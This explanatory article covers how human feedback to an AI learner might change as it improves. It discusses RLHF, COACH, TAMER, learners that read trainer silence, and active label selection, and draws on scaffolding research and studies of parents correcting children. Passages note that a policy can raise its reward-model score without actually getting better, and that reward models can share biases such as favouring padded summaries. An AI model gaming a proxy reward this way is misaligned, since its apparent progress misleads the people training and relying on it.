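# How human feedback to an AI learner should change as the learner improves

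## What can change in feedback, and what it means to reduce it

In AI training, human feedback is information that people give a system about its behaviour so that it behaves better later. It may be a score, a choice between two answers, a corrected draft or an example to copy. The best-known method that uses it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF for the first ChatGPT, and developers now combine it with several other kinds of training.

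A piano teacher may correct a beginner at every bar but let an advanced pupil play a whole sonata before commenting. It is less obvious whether people who train AI systems should do something similar. As the learner (the person or AI system whose behaviour should improve) gets better, trainers could change the kind or amount of feedback they give, or the difficulty of the tasks they set. Each of these changes needs its own evidence.

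### How an AI system learns from people's judgments

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training a model to summarise Reddit posts, a task similar to writing short summaries of long reports. The researchers started with a language model that had already learned to predict text, and trained it further to imitate summaries that the posters had written. This produced the first policy, where a policy is the learner's current rule for choosing actions or, in this case, for producing text.

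1. The policy writes summaries. People look at two summaries of the same post, some of them from the policy and some from other sources, and pick the better one.
2. The researchers train a reward model, a second model that learns from these choices to score summaries in people's place.
3. They adjust the policy so that its summaries earn higher scores.
4. The improved policy writes new summaries, people compare those, and the cycle starts again.

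The reward model links choices to scores by a simple rule. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for summary $y$ of post $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

Two summaries with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring summary about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero. After training, the researchers shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

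In step 3 the policy does not simply chase the score. It maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the first one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows when the policy favours summaries that the first policy would hardly ever have written. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the policy's output varied and partly to keep that output close to what the reward model had seen in training.

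That second purpose affects how feedback should change. People compare summaries written by a particular policy. As the policy improves, it may write summaries unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model's scores for those summaries are unreliable. The obvious remedy is on-policy feedback, which means asking people to judge what the current policy produces. Stiennon and colleagues collected new comparisons in large batches, retraining on everything they had collected so far, and published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred the summaries of their smaller feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation.

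Other methods drop or replace part of this cycle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also describes TAMER, an early method in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method, a program checks the learner's answers, as it can for many mathematics problems. Summaries have no answer key, so people's judgments still matter there.

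### The forms of feedback

Suppose the report concerns a road bridge. The inspectors found a cracked bearing, and the model's summary leaves it out. An editor at the engineering firm can respond in several ways:

- Evaluative feedback is a judgment of how good the summary was. She gives it three points out of seven.
- A comparison is a judgment of which of two summaries is better. She picks the one that mentions the bearing.
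- A correction shows what the model should have done in place of what it did. She writes in the missing sentence.
- A demonstration is an example of good work. She writes her own summary of the report, and need never have seen the model's.

A comparison is quick to make but gives the learner little information. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), which builds a taxonomy of feedback for language models from education research, points out that calling one answer better than another hardly shows how good either is or how to improve them. Both summaries of the bridge report may be bad. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. The Reddit models learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation alone, but the choices don't show whether the judges wanted more words or the extra content that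 came with them. A correction is far more specific, but someone has to know the right sentence and take the time to write it.

Demonstrations have a different limit. In the Reddit experiment, judges preferred the trained models' summaries to those the first policy had imitated. Once a learner has surpassed its demonstrators, it probably has little to learn from more examples of the same quality. But a person who could not have written the better summary may still recognise it when she sees two side by side. This is one plausible reason for the useful form of feedback to change as the learner improves.

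### What else a trainer can vary

The simplest thing to change is how often the learner gets feedback. The editor can judge every summary or every tenth one, and she can judge each sentence or only the whole summary. The difference is large in robotics and games, where people often judge a trajectory, which is a whole sequence of situations and actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains that this is practical because nobody has to label every step.

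Feedback can also be immediate or delayed. Education researchers disagree about which is better, and Borges and colleagues report that several of them think it depends on the complexity of the task or on the learner. One such view is that feedback should wait if learners can find and fix their own mistakes, which would make delay more suitable as they improve.

The trainer also picks the task. A two-page memo is easier to summarise than a 300-page inquiry. A common measure of difficulty is the pass rate, the share of a learner's attempts at a task that succeed. It depends on both the task and the learner, so a memo that an early policy fails to summarise may be trivial for a later one.

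Finally, feedback can be contingent on what the learner does, as when the editor explains about bearings because the model has just omitted one. It can also follow a fixed schedule. She might comment on every summary in the first month and on one in ten afterwards, whatever the summaries looked like. Such a schedule reduces feedback over time whether or not the learner has improved, so an experiment in which it works is no evidence for contingent feedback. Similarly, a trainer who moves from constant corrections to occasional scores has changed both the form and the frequency of feedback, and will not know which made the difference.

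### Three meanings of "less feedback"

People who recommend less feedback for a better learner may have quite different reductions in mind.

Reducing feedback may mean commenting less on behaviour that the learner has already mastered. For example, an editor reviewing a model's summaries of bridge reports could stop praising it for mentioning damage once every summary does so. She could still work the same number of hours by spending the time on what the model gets wrong. Whether this is wise depends on what the model can do afterwards, including whether it still mentions the damage.

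They may mean asking people fewer questions in total, usually to save money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents the reward model as a way to keep human preferences in the training while asking people less often. The learner does not get less feedback, because the reward model scores its output in people's place. A laboratory that halves its labelling bill this way can judge the saving by whether the policy turns out as good as before.

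Or they may mean less checking of a system in use. The model now writes summaries that somebody will use to decide whether to close a bridge, and the firm wonders if the editor must still read them all. The editor now reads them to catch errors before they do harm, whether or not anyone uses the findings for further training. Even a system with nothing more to learn from its editor about ordinary reports can fail when a client sends a report in a format that wasn't in its training data.

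Evidence for one of these reductions is not evidence for another. If pupils remember more after fewer comments, it doesn't follow that a reward model needs fewer comparisons. If a reward model does well with half the comparisons, the editor can't tell from that how often the finished system will omit a cracked bearing.

### Scaffolding and fading

The idea that good help shrinks as the learner improves comes from the psychology of teaching. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a translation of a text written before his death in 1934, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described the zone of proximal development, the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. He was objecting to colleagues who thought that teaching had to wait until a child's memory and attention had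 matured. Two children who can solve the same problems alone can have different zones, as Pea explains in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), and Vygotsky thought the level a child reaches with help was the better guide for instruction. If the summarising model fails on a 300-page inquiry but succeeds when someone marks the chapters that matter, the task would be inside its zone.

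David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the word scaffolding in 1976, in a paper on a tutor who helped young children build a wooden pyramid. They used it to mean help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. The tutor simplified the task, pointed out what mattered, kept frustration down and sometimes demonstrated a step. The education writer Hendrick writes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that they did not cite Vygotsky, and that later researchers linked scaffolding to his ideas.

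Fading, the planned reduction of help or feedback as the learner improves, got its name later still. Pea believes that Collins, Brown and Newman introduced the term in 1989, when they wrote about a master who cuts back to hints and small refinements once the apprentice has a grasp of the skill. LearnLab's *Fading* lists several things a trainer can fade, including the solved steps in a worked example, which are removed gradually until the student supplies them all, and the timing of feedback, which moves from immediate to delayed.

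Pea argues that fading is part of what scaffolding means. If the support never goes away, the person and the support are doing the job together, and he says this should be called distributed intelligence rather than help with learning. His distinction fits the summariser. An editor who reads drafts to train the model is scaffolding and should expect to withdraw. But an editor who signs off every safety report may be a permanent part of how the firm produces them, and the model's progress alone gives her no reason to leave.

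Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, first given as a keynote address in 2002, sets out five levels of help a tutor can give. In the bridge report example, from least to most help, the editor could make a general remark ("something is missing"), ask a specific question ("what did the inspectors find under the deck?"), ask a specific question and highlight a paragraph, offer a choice between two sentences, or write the sentence herself. If the learner is in trouble, the tutor helps at once, and gives more help if that fails. After the learner succeeds with help, the tutor offers less the next time. Wood calls this contingent tutoring and admits that this ideal is almost impossible to achieve, partly because the tutor must remember how much help each earlier success required. He also could not say in advance how long a tutor should let a learner struggle before stepping in.

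The rule also has weaker support than its fame suggests. It rests largely on a 1978 experiment by Wood and two colleagues with 32 children, eight for each teaching method. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated it with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to demonstration, verbal instruction, a mixture of the two, or contingent help. Their tutors followed the instructions about as faithfully as the original ones had (68.9% against 70%). Children who had received contingent help did no better than the others when they then worked alone. Smit, in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, warns against concluding that scaffolding never works, and a block puzzle for three-year-olds is a narrow test. Still, a trainer who wants to give an AI system more help after failure and less after success cannot cite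 the 1978 experiment as proof that the rule works, even for children.

### Practice performance and the retention test

Smit and colleagues tested the children alone because a learner does better with a helper than by herself, so her work during practice overstates what she has learned. Her work during practice can also understate what she has learned. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes that carry over to new situations, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during practice or just after it.

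They illustrate the gap with a classic experiment on rats in a maze. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer errors. Another group found none for ten days and wandered about. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the second group's errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the first, which showed that these rats had been learning the maze all along. In a 1929 experiment on word lists, Krueger had some people stop as soon as they could recall every word and had others continue for as many trials again. Scores could not improve during the extra trials, yet the people who continued remembered more up to 28 days later. Krueger varied practice, and feedback may behave differently, but his result is a reason for caution about stopping when a learner reaches a perfect score.

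Psychologists therefore give a retention test, without feedback, some time after practice ends. The delay matters because people who meet a high standard at the end of training may fall short some months later, as the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes. They may also fail when the task or the setting changes.

An AI system needs a somewhat different test, because its parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further, so it won't forget how to summarise after a month without practice. The nearest equivalent is to test its behaviour on new tasks after training stops, without hints in the prompt or an editor repairing its drafts. The reward model's scores during training are not a substitute, because they correspond to practice performance. Lambert warns that the reward signal is at best a stand-in for what people want, so a policy can raise its score without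 getting better. Fresh human judgments are safer. Stiennon and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test when they had their Reddit-trained models summarise newspaper articles, which the models had never learned to do. People rated the larger model's summaries nearly as highly as summaries of similar length from a model trained specifically on news.

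## What mathematical models of teaching predict

A trainer can mark a learner's behaviour against a fixed standard, so that the same summary gets the same mark in the first month and the twelfth, or mark it for improvement over what that learner usually does. As the learner gets better, its marks rise under a fixed standard, but marks for improvement have to shrink because a learner that already does the right thing has little left to improve. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) worked out the mathematics of marking for improvement and built a learning algorithm around it.

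### Marking for improvement

Let $s$ be the situation the learner faces and $a$ an action it could take. The argument needs three quantities from reinforcement learning:

- $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its current policy afterwards.
- $V(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. This is the average of the $Q$ values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: $V(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$.
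- $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of the feedback a good trainer gives. If the learner comes to choose one action every time, $V$ equals the $Q$ of that action, so its advantage is zero and the trainer stops giving feedback on it. Meanwhile $V$ has risen, so a mediocre action that was once better than the learner's average may now be worse, and would then get negative feedback.

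In the earlier example of the editor and the cracked bearing, a summary can omit the bearing (worth 0), mention it vaguely (worth 5) or describe it fully (worth 10). Writing the summary ends the task, so these values don't depend on the policy. For each of three policies, the table shows the advantage of each action and the average absolute value of the feedback per summary.

| Chance of omitting, vague mention, full description | $V$ | Omitting | Vague mention | Full description | Average size |
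|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.99 | 9.95 | −9.95 | −4.95 | +0.05 | 0.1 |

The beginner in the top row usually leaves the bearing out, so a vague mention earns +4.5. Once the learner describes the bearing fully nine times in ten, a vague mention earns −4.5 and a full description only +0.5. By the bottom row, the average feedback has fallen to about 0.1 per summary, but a vague mention still earns −4.95. As the learner improves, praise for the right action shrinks, while corrections stay large but become rarer.

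This is close to what textbooks on behaviour modification recommend. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, trainers learn to praise less as the animal adopts a behaviour, to give larger rewards for larger improvements, and to reward a halfway step at first but punish it later.

Feedback of this kind is large when the learner's behaviour varies between better and worse actions, so its size does not measure skill. The beginner in the top row receives 0.9 per summary, as much as the competent learner in the middle row, and a learner that always omitted the bearing would receive zero. This dependence on variation is also why the pass rate matters when trainers choose tasks.

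The difference between actions also stays the same, with the full description scoring 5 points more than the vague mention in every row. So as the learner improves, the ideal trainer shifts the zero point of her marks but keeps the same distance between right and wrong. The derivation does not support an editor who halves all her marks, or who stops marking mistakes when she stops praising successes.

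The model predicts that she will make fewer and smaller marks as the learner improves, but she still has to read as much. In the bottom row, one summary in a hundred is vague, so she has to read about a hundred to find it. If she reads only one summary in ten, she will correct about one error per thousand summaries and miss nine.

### COACH, a learner built for shrinking praise

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It works like this:

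1. The learner observes its situation and draws an action at random, using the probabilities in its current policy.
2. The trainer responds with a number $f$, which is positive for praise, negative for criticism and zero if she does nothing.
3. The algorithm calculates which small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would make that action more likely.
4. It changes the parameters in that direction, in proportion to $f$:

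$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for rare actions having fewer chances to receive feedback. A negative $f$ makes the action less likely, and a zero leaves the policy unchanged. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, these steps on average raise the learner's expected reward until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

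A local optimum may still be a poor policy. The beginner in the table never tries the full description, so it never earns the +9.5 for it. Someone has to show it the full description or make it experiment. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest starting the policy with demonstrations and then refining it with interactive feedback. This gives a trainer one reason to change the form of feedback over time as well as its size.

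A trainer who never fades her praise can still teach a COACH learner, because the proof works if $f$ equals $Q(s,a)$ minus any amount that is the same for every action in that situation. Subtracting $V$ gives praise that shrinks as the learner improves. Subtracting nothing keeps the marks at 0, 5 and 10, but the average update is identical, because the probabilities of the actions must sum to one and an equal push to all of them cancels out. Individual updates are noisier with constant marks, since even the vague summary gets a push of +5 whenever it appears.

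*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) supports the same point by proving that E-COACH, a variant of COACH, converges under advantage feedback, under the task's own reward, and under a score of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. An expert learner would keep receiving 1 at every step under the last scheme. The paper also corrects the earlier work by showing that the original COACH can settle on an inferior policy when later rewards count for less than immediate ones, because it ignores this discount. E-COACH includes the discount in each update.

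Real trainers also react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, while the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues used, picked an action every 33 milliseconds. Their real-time version of the algorithm therefore applies feedback to the action from six steps earlier and keeps a decaying record of the actions before that, so that a single strong reward can reinforce a whole sequence. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. The researcher gave less praise as the robot improved and concentrated on what still needed work. A demonstration by an expert trainer who knew the algorithm is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it shows that the method can work outside a simulation.

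### TAMER, and how faint praise can undo a lesson

TAMER, the early score-based method, treats the same scores differently. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe an agent that predicts the score the trainer would give to each action in each situation. After every non-zero score, the agent moves its prediction towards the score it received. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future scores, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already taken long-term effects into account.

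TAMER thus treats a score as a lasting property of the action. Knox and Stone suspected, however, that trainers would expect more for the same praise as the agent improved, so they called for a prediction method that could adapt to changing scores. But this adaptation causes a problem. If the editor gives +9.5 for a full description early on and +0.05 later, a TAMER agent then lowers its predicted score for full descriptions each time she praises one.

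MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on the robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever the ball was in view and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder alone. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove off.

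For example, suppose that after the burst the agent predicts a score of 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. If staying then earns a single reward of 1, the agent lowers its prediction for staying. If it moves the prediction halfway to 1, staying drops to 4.5 and driving forward now has the higher score. With COACH, any positive feedback, however small, strengthens the action.

The same researchers compared the two methods in a small grid world, with a program acting as the trainer and 99 runs for each combination. When the program gave feedback equal to the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs had still not improved after 100 attempts at the task. When the program gave a fixed score for each action, both learned well and TAMER was slightly ahead. Which algorithm works better therefore depends on how the trainer gives feedback, and a trainer who plans to reduce her praise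 over time needs one that still treats a small amount of praise as positive.

### How the learner reads silence

Trainers who taper their feedback usually end up giving none. Neither COACH nor TAMER updates the agent when it receives no feedback. For TAMER, Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because she was satisfied. It is therefore safer to stop praising a TAMER agent altogether than to praise it weakly.

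A learner that counts silence as a score of zero is more fragile. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested one that averages all the scores an action has received, including silences. Suppose a trainer praises the right action five times, then says nothing the next 45 times the learner takes it. If praise scores 1, that action's average is now 0.1. A wrong action that she ignored four times and praised once by mistake averages 0.2, so the learner switches to it.

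Loftin and colleagues argue that silence is evidence, and that its meaning depends on the trainer. In their model she misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks it right, she stays silent with probability $\mu^+$, and if she thinks it wrong, with probability $\mu^-$. This gives

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ +\varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

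Suppose a trainer withholds 10% of rewards and 90% of punishments ($\mu^+=0.1$, $\mu^-=0.9$), with a 5% error rate. She is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so her silence is strong evidence of a mistake. If the two values are swapped, she mostly punishes, and her silence is strong evidence that the action was right. If she is equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions, her silence carries no information.

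Of 227 sessions in which volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase rats, 125 used mainly reward, 6 used mainly punishment, and most of the rest balanced the two. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where giving and withholding treats is standard practice. Balanced feedback was much more common among paid online workers.

Fading feedback can mislead a learner that has correctly inferred that its trainer usually praises right actions and stays silent after wrong ones. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that a full description is right, and the editor, now satisfied, stops praising full descriptions, thinking that this shows trust. Under the figures above, each silence multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.14/0.86, or about one sixth. After three silences, the learner's confidence falls to 30%, even though the task hasn't changed.

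Loftin and colleagues built a learner, SABL, that applies this model with a strategy fixed in advance, and another, I-SABL, that infers the strategy. I-SABL does this by checking whether silence tended to follow right or wrong choices in situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right action. In a trial with volunteers, SABL reached a perfect policy in 53% of sessions, against 17% for a learner that ignored silence and 19% for one that scored it as zero. Reading silence can't explain that lead, because this version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence too. The lead probably came from treating feedback as fallible evidence instead of an amount to average. The follow-up trial with I-SABL is a better test of reading silence. I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps than SABL to reach a perfect policy, though only 26 people completed that trial. The model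 also assumes that a trainer's strategy stays the same, as its designers acknowledge, so it cannot represent a trainer who gives less feedback over time.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded moves in the video game Pac-Man and stayed silent about 30% of the time. The learner did best when it treated silence as "good", even when the researchers had told people that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. However, the recorded moves were much better than random play, and a learner that marked every one of them as good also beat one that marked them all as bad. Treating silence as approval may therefore be sensible for a competent learner but terrible for a beginner.

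Their learner handles fading well for a separate reason. It counts a teacher's positive judgments of an action, subtracts the negative ones, and calls the result $\delta$. If each judgment is correct with probability $C$, the probability that the action is good is

$$P(\text{good})=\frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta}+(1-C)^{\delta}}$$

Cederborg and colleagues set $C$ to 0.7, so the first instance of praise raises the probability from 50% to 70%. Five instances bring it to 98.6%, and a sixth adds less than one percentage point. A teacher who stops after five loses almost nothing, provided the learner ignores her silence, because the count then doesn't change.

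### What one more label is worth

That sixth praise introduces a different argument for less feedback, one more relevant to language models. The people who train these models mostly compare two answers to the same request, so $V$ is the same for both and cancels out. The training algorithm can also do the subtraction. For example, the method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) turns the judgments into estimates of advantage before updating the policy. Trainers therefore don't have to ration praise, though a laboratory can limit the number of comparisons it pays for.

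Suppose two reward models fit all the comparisons collected so far equally well, and the laboratory is considering whether to ask people about one more pair of summaries. If both models give the first summary a 95% chance of winning, either answer leaves them tied. If one model says 95% and the other 5%, the answer will nearly settle which of them to trust. The expected information gain puts a number on this:

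$$I=H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is a model's predicted chance that the first summary wins, the bars mean an average over the models, and $H$ measures how unpredictable the answer is. The pair on which the models disagree is worth about 0.71 bits, and the pair on which they agree is worth nothing. A pair that both models put at 50% is also worth nothing, even though its outcome is unpredictable. People may be divided about those two summaries, and one more vote won't show which model is better.

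The first version of RLHF, in 2017, used a rough form of this idea. It trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls this a crude approximation of the best possible gain. Later methods try to improve on it without requiring too much computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates the reward model's uncertainty after every answer, using a technique that engineers use to track moving objects. Doing this for all the parameters of a large network would take far too much computation, so the method tracks only a small number of combinations of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on how many labels a learner needs. This guarantee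 adapts to the difficulty of the problem, whereas earlier ones mostly covered the worst case.

As a learner improves, the value of another label can fall or rise. After thousands of comparisons about bridge reports, the reward model predicts with high confidence that people prefer summaries that mention the damage, so another label on that question is nearly worthless. Then the policy starts to add repair recommendations, which no judge has compared. Labels become valuable again, although the policy is better than it was a month ago. A schedule that cuts labelling by a fixed amount each month would reduce it just when more is needed. The laboratory would do better to base the amount of labelling on how far the policy's summaries have moved from those people have judged.

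The reward model's uncertainty can also determine which judge compares a pair of responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge* sends a pair to a stronger, more expensive AI judge only when that uncertainty is high.

All of this depends on the reward model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If they have all learned from the Reddit data that longer summaries are better, they will agree about a padded summary, and the formula will assign no value to asking a person. It is also unclear how much selecting by uncertainty adds in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares it with random selection under equal budgets, for a policy trained by DPO on its own fresh output, and finds random selection hard to beat. One plausible explanation is that the current policy's output is already varied and relevant, so asking about any of it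 gives most of the benefit.

### A teacher who knows the answer

To give feedback that exactly matches the advantage formula, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, and see its policy. In practice, she guesses the policy from what the learner does. People do seem to make such guesses, since in an experiment with a virtual dog they judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before.

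A wrong guess about the learner's usual level does little harm in the bridge example. If the editor still thinks the model is a beginner, she marks each description against 0.5 instead of 9.5. All her marks are 9 points too high, but the full description still scores 5 points higher than the vague one, and a COACH learner still moves in the right direction on average. A wrong guess does more harm in longer tasks, because the value of an action then depends on what the learner will do next, which the editor also has to predict.

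People may instead judge behaviour by regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, whatever the learner usually does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this possibility. The full description would then earn 0, the vague one −5 and the omission −10 at every stage. The average size of the feedback would still fall, from 9.5 to 0.5 to 0.05 across the three rows of the table. But the editor would never praise a halfway step, so a beginner would receive only criticism until it found the full description. Both models therefore predict less feedback as the learner improves, but they differ on how to treat a poor learner.

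Errors about $Q$ are far more serious, and no choice of yardstick helps. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a user can train a robot to do a backflip without being able to do one herself. With TAMER or COACH, though, she must work out which actions deserve credit and foresee their long-term consequences. Suppose the editor finds full descriptions tedious and believes that a vague mention is worth 12. She will then praise vagueness and criticise detail, and COACH will steadily teach the model to be vague. As the model becomes vaguer, her feedback will shrink towards zero, just as it would if the model were learning the right thing.

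## How people change their feedback as a learner improves

The advantage model predicts that a good trainer praises a success less as it becomes routine, and eventually punishes halfway steps that she used to reward. In 1957 the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that parents teach children to talk in much this way. They at first reward anything that vaguely resembles normal speech, then insist on something closer once these attempts become frequent. Two years later the linguist Noam Chomsky replied that he could find no support for the idea that children need such careful shaping. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995), a study of family conversations, quotes both men. Researchers can settle part of this dispute by using recordings of such conversations to check how adults respond to a child's mistakes, and whether they respond that way less often as the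 child improves.

### Parents and children

Parents rarely correct grammar outright. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that whether parents said "right" or "wrong" was not associated with whether the child's sentence was grammatical. But parents often say back what the child meant, in the correct form. *Conversation et reformulation dans l'acquisition du langage* (Clark, 2014) gives the example of a two-year-old who told the father carrying them "don't fall me downstairs". He answered that he wouldn't drop the child downstairs, and the child then said "don't drop me downstairs". Linguists call the father's reply a reformulation. He was only offering reassurance, but his reply also corrected the child by using the word "drop".

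Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated mistaken sentences significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary and sentence structure at similar rates, and reformulated more often for younger children, who made more errors.

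The number of reformulations can fall even if parents haven't changed, because the child makes fewer errors. Suppose a child makes 40 errors an hour at age two and 8 at age four, and her parents reformulate half of them throughout. Their reformulations drop from 20 an hour to 4. To tell whether parents have cut back, we need the share of errors they reformulate. Clark puts it at 40 to 60% before the age of three and a half, which suggests a lower rate afterwards.

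Morgan and colleagues provide better evidence. They studied two kinds of error in recordings of the same three children. One was leaving out "a" or "the". The other was leaving out or misplacing the auxiliary verb in a question, as in "why you didn't put the top on?". Children keep making this second error until they are older. The table shows how often adults' replies to each kind of error repaired it.

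| Child | Missing article: age in years and months | Replies that repaired it | Faulty question: age in years and months | Replies that repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1;6 to 2;4 | 41% | 1;11 to 2;4 | 26% |
| Adam | 2;6 to 3;6 | 35% | 2;9 to 4;10 | 8% |
| Sarah | 2;3 to 3;8 | 35% | 2;9 to 5;1 | 6% |

Adam asked 1,553 faulty questions in these recordings, more than he asked correctly, and adults corrected few of them. The comparison doesn't separate age from type of error, and a misplaced "didn't" may bother parents less than a missing "the". But Morgan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the link between errors and reformulations was strongest in the third year of life and weak or absent during most of the time children spend learning to form questions. So parents probably correct a smaller share of errors as children get older, even while the errors are still common.

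This differs from how a tutor fades help. Clark argues that parents reformulate to understand the child, not to teach grammar, which may explain the difference. When a four-year-old asks "why you didn't put the top on?", her meaning is clear, so her mother just answers.

### Whether children use reformulations

Children notice at least some of these corrections. According to Clark, they repeat the adult's form about 20% of the time, and accept or reject the adult's interpretation about another 20%. *Of mouses and mans* (Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky, 2022) reports less encouraging results from a much larger sample, using recordings of 223 children to study irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet". Adults reformulated 27.3% of the errors and never reformulated a correct plural, so a child could treat every reformulation as a sign of a mistake. Yet after hearing a reformulation, children were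 twice as likely to repeat the error as to adopt the correct form.

Immediate repetition may be the wrong measure, since a child could learn something and show it weeks later. Morgan and colleagues looked for delayed effects. They point out that a child's grammar improves with age and therefore correlates with any running total, such as the number of animal crackers the child has eaten. After removing the trend over time, they found that more reformulations mostly predicted worse grammar over the following weeks, although they predicted better grammar at some of the longest delays. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reformulations teach grammar. It doesn't show that they do harm, because parents may reformulate more when a child is having more trouble than usual, and statistical controls based on three children can't fully rule that out.

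Experiments avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In the 1990s Matthew Saxton taught children invented irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Children learned the forms much better when the experimenter reformulated their errors than when he supplied the form first. Waller and colleagues adapted the method to a counting game with familiar words, played by 59 three- and four-year-olds. Children who heard the correct plural before their turn made fewer errors afterwards than at the start, while those who heard reformulations showed no reliable improvement. The difference in improvement between the two groups was not significant, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that hearing the word first is better. Saxton's children may have gained more from correction because they knew they were there to learn new words, while the others were busy counting. After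 a further experiment with a simpler game, Waller and colleagues concluded that children can use implicit corrections in at least some contexts.

### From explaining to judging

Parents have many aims besides teaching, but *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied people who were given the job of teaching and could do it in their own words. 104 pairs, recruited online, played ten levels of a game. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and had eight seconds per level, enough to reach one corner. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was, but only the teacher could see the values. After each level, the teacher could send any number of chat messages.

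The researchers sorted the messages into types. Evaluative messages, such as "keep it up excellent", appeared in 63% of episodes. Descriptive messages, which told the learner something about the task ("the light-blue squares are high valued"), appeared in 34%. Messages that the researchers called imperative, such as the correction "top left would have been better", appeared in only 6%. Sumers and colleagues think imperatives were rare because spelling out the best route is harder than describing what is valuable.

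Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first, then moved to evaluations such as "good job" as their learners' scores rose. On the sixth level, learners scored badly and teachers went back to describing. This return to longer explanations suggests that teachers had not switched to evaluation only because they were tired of typing.

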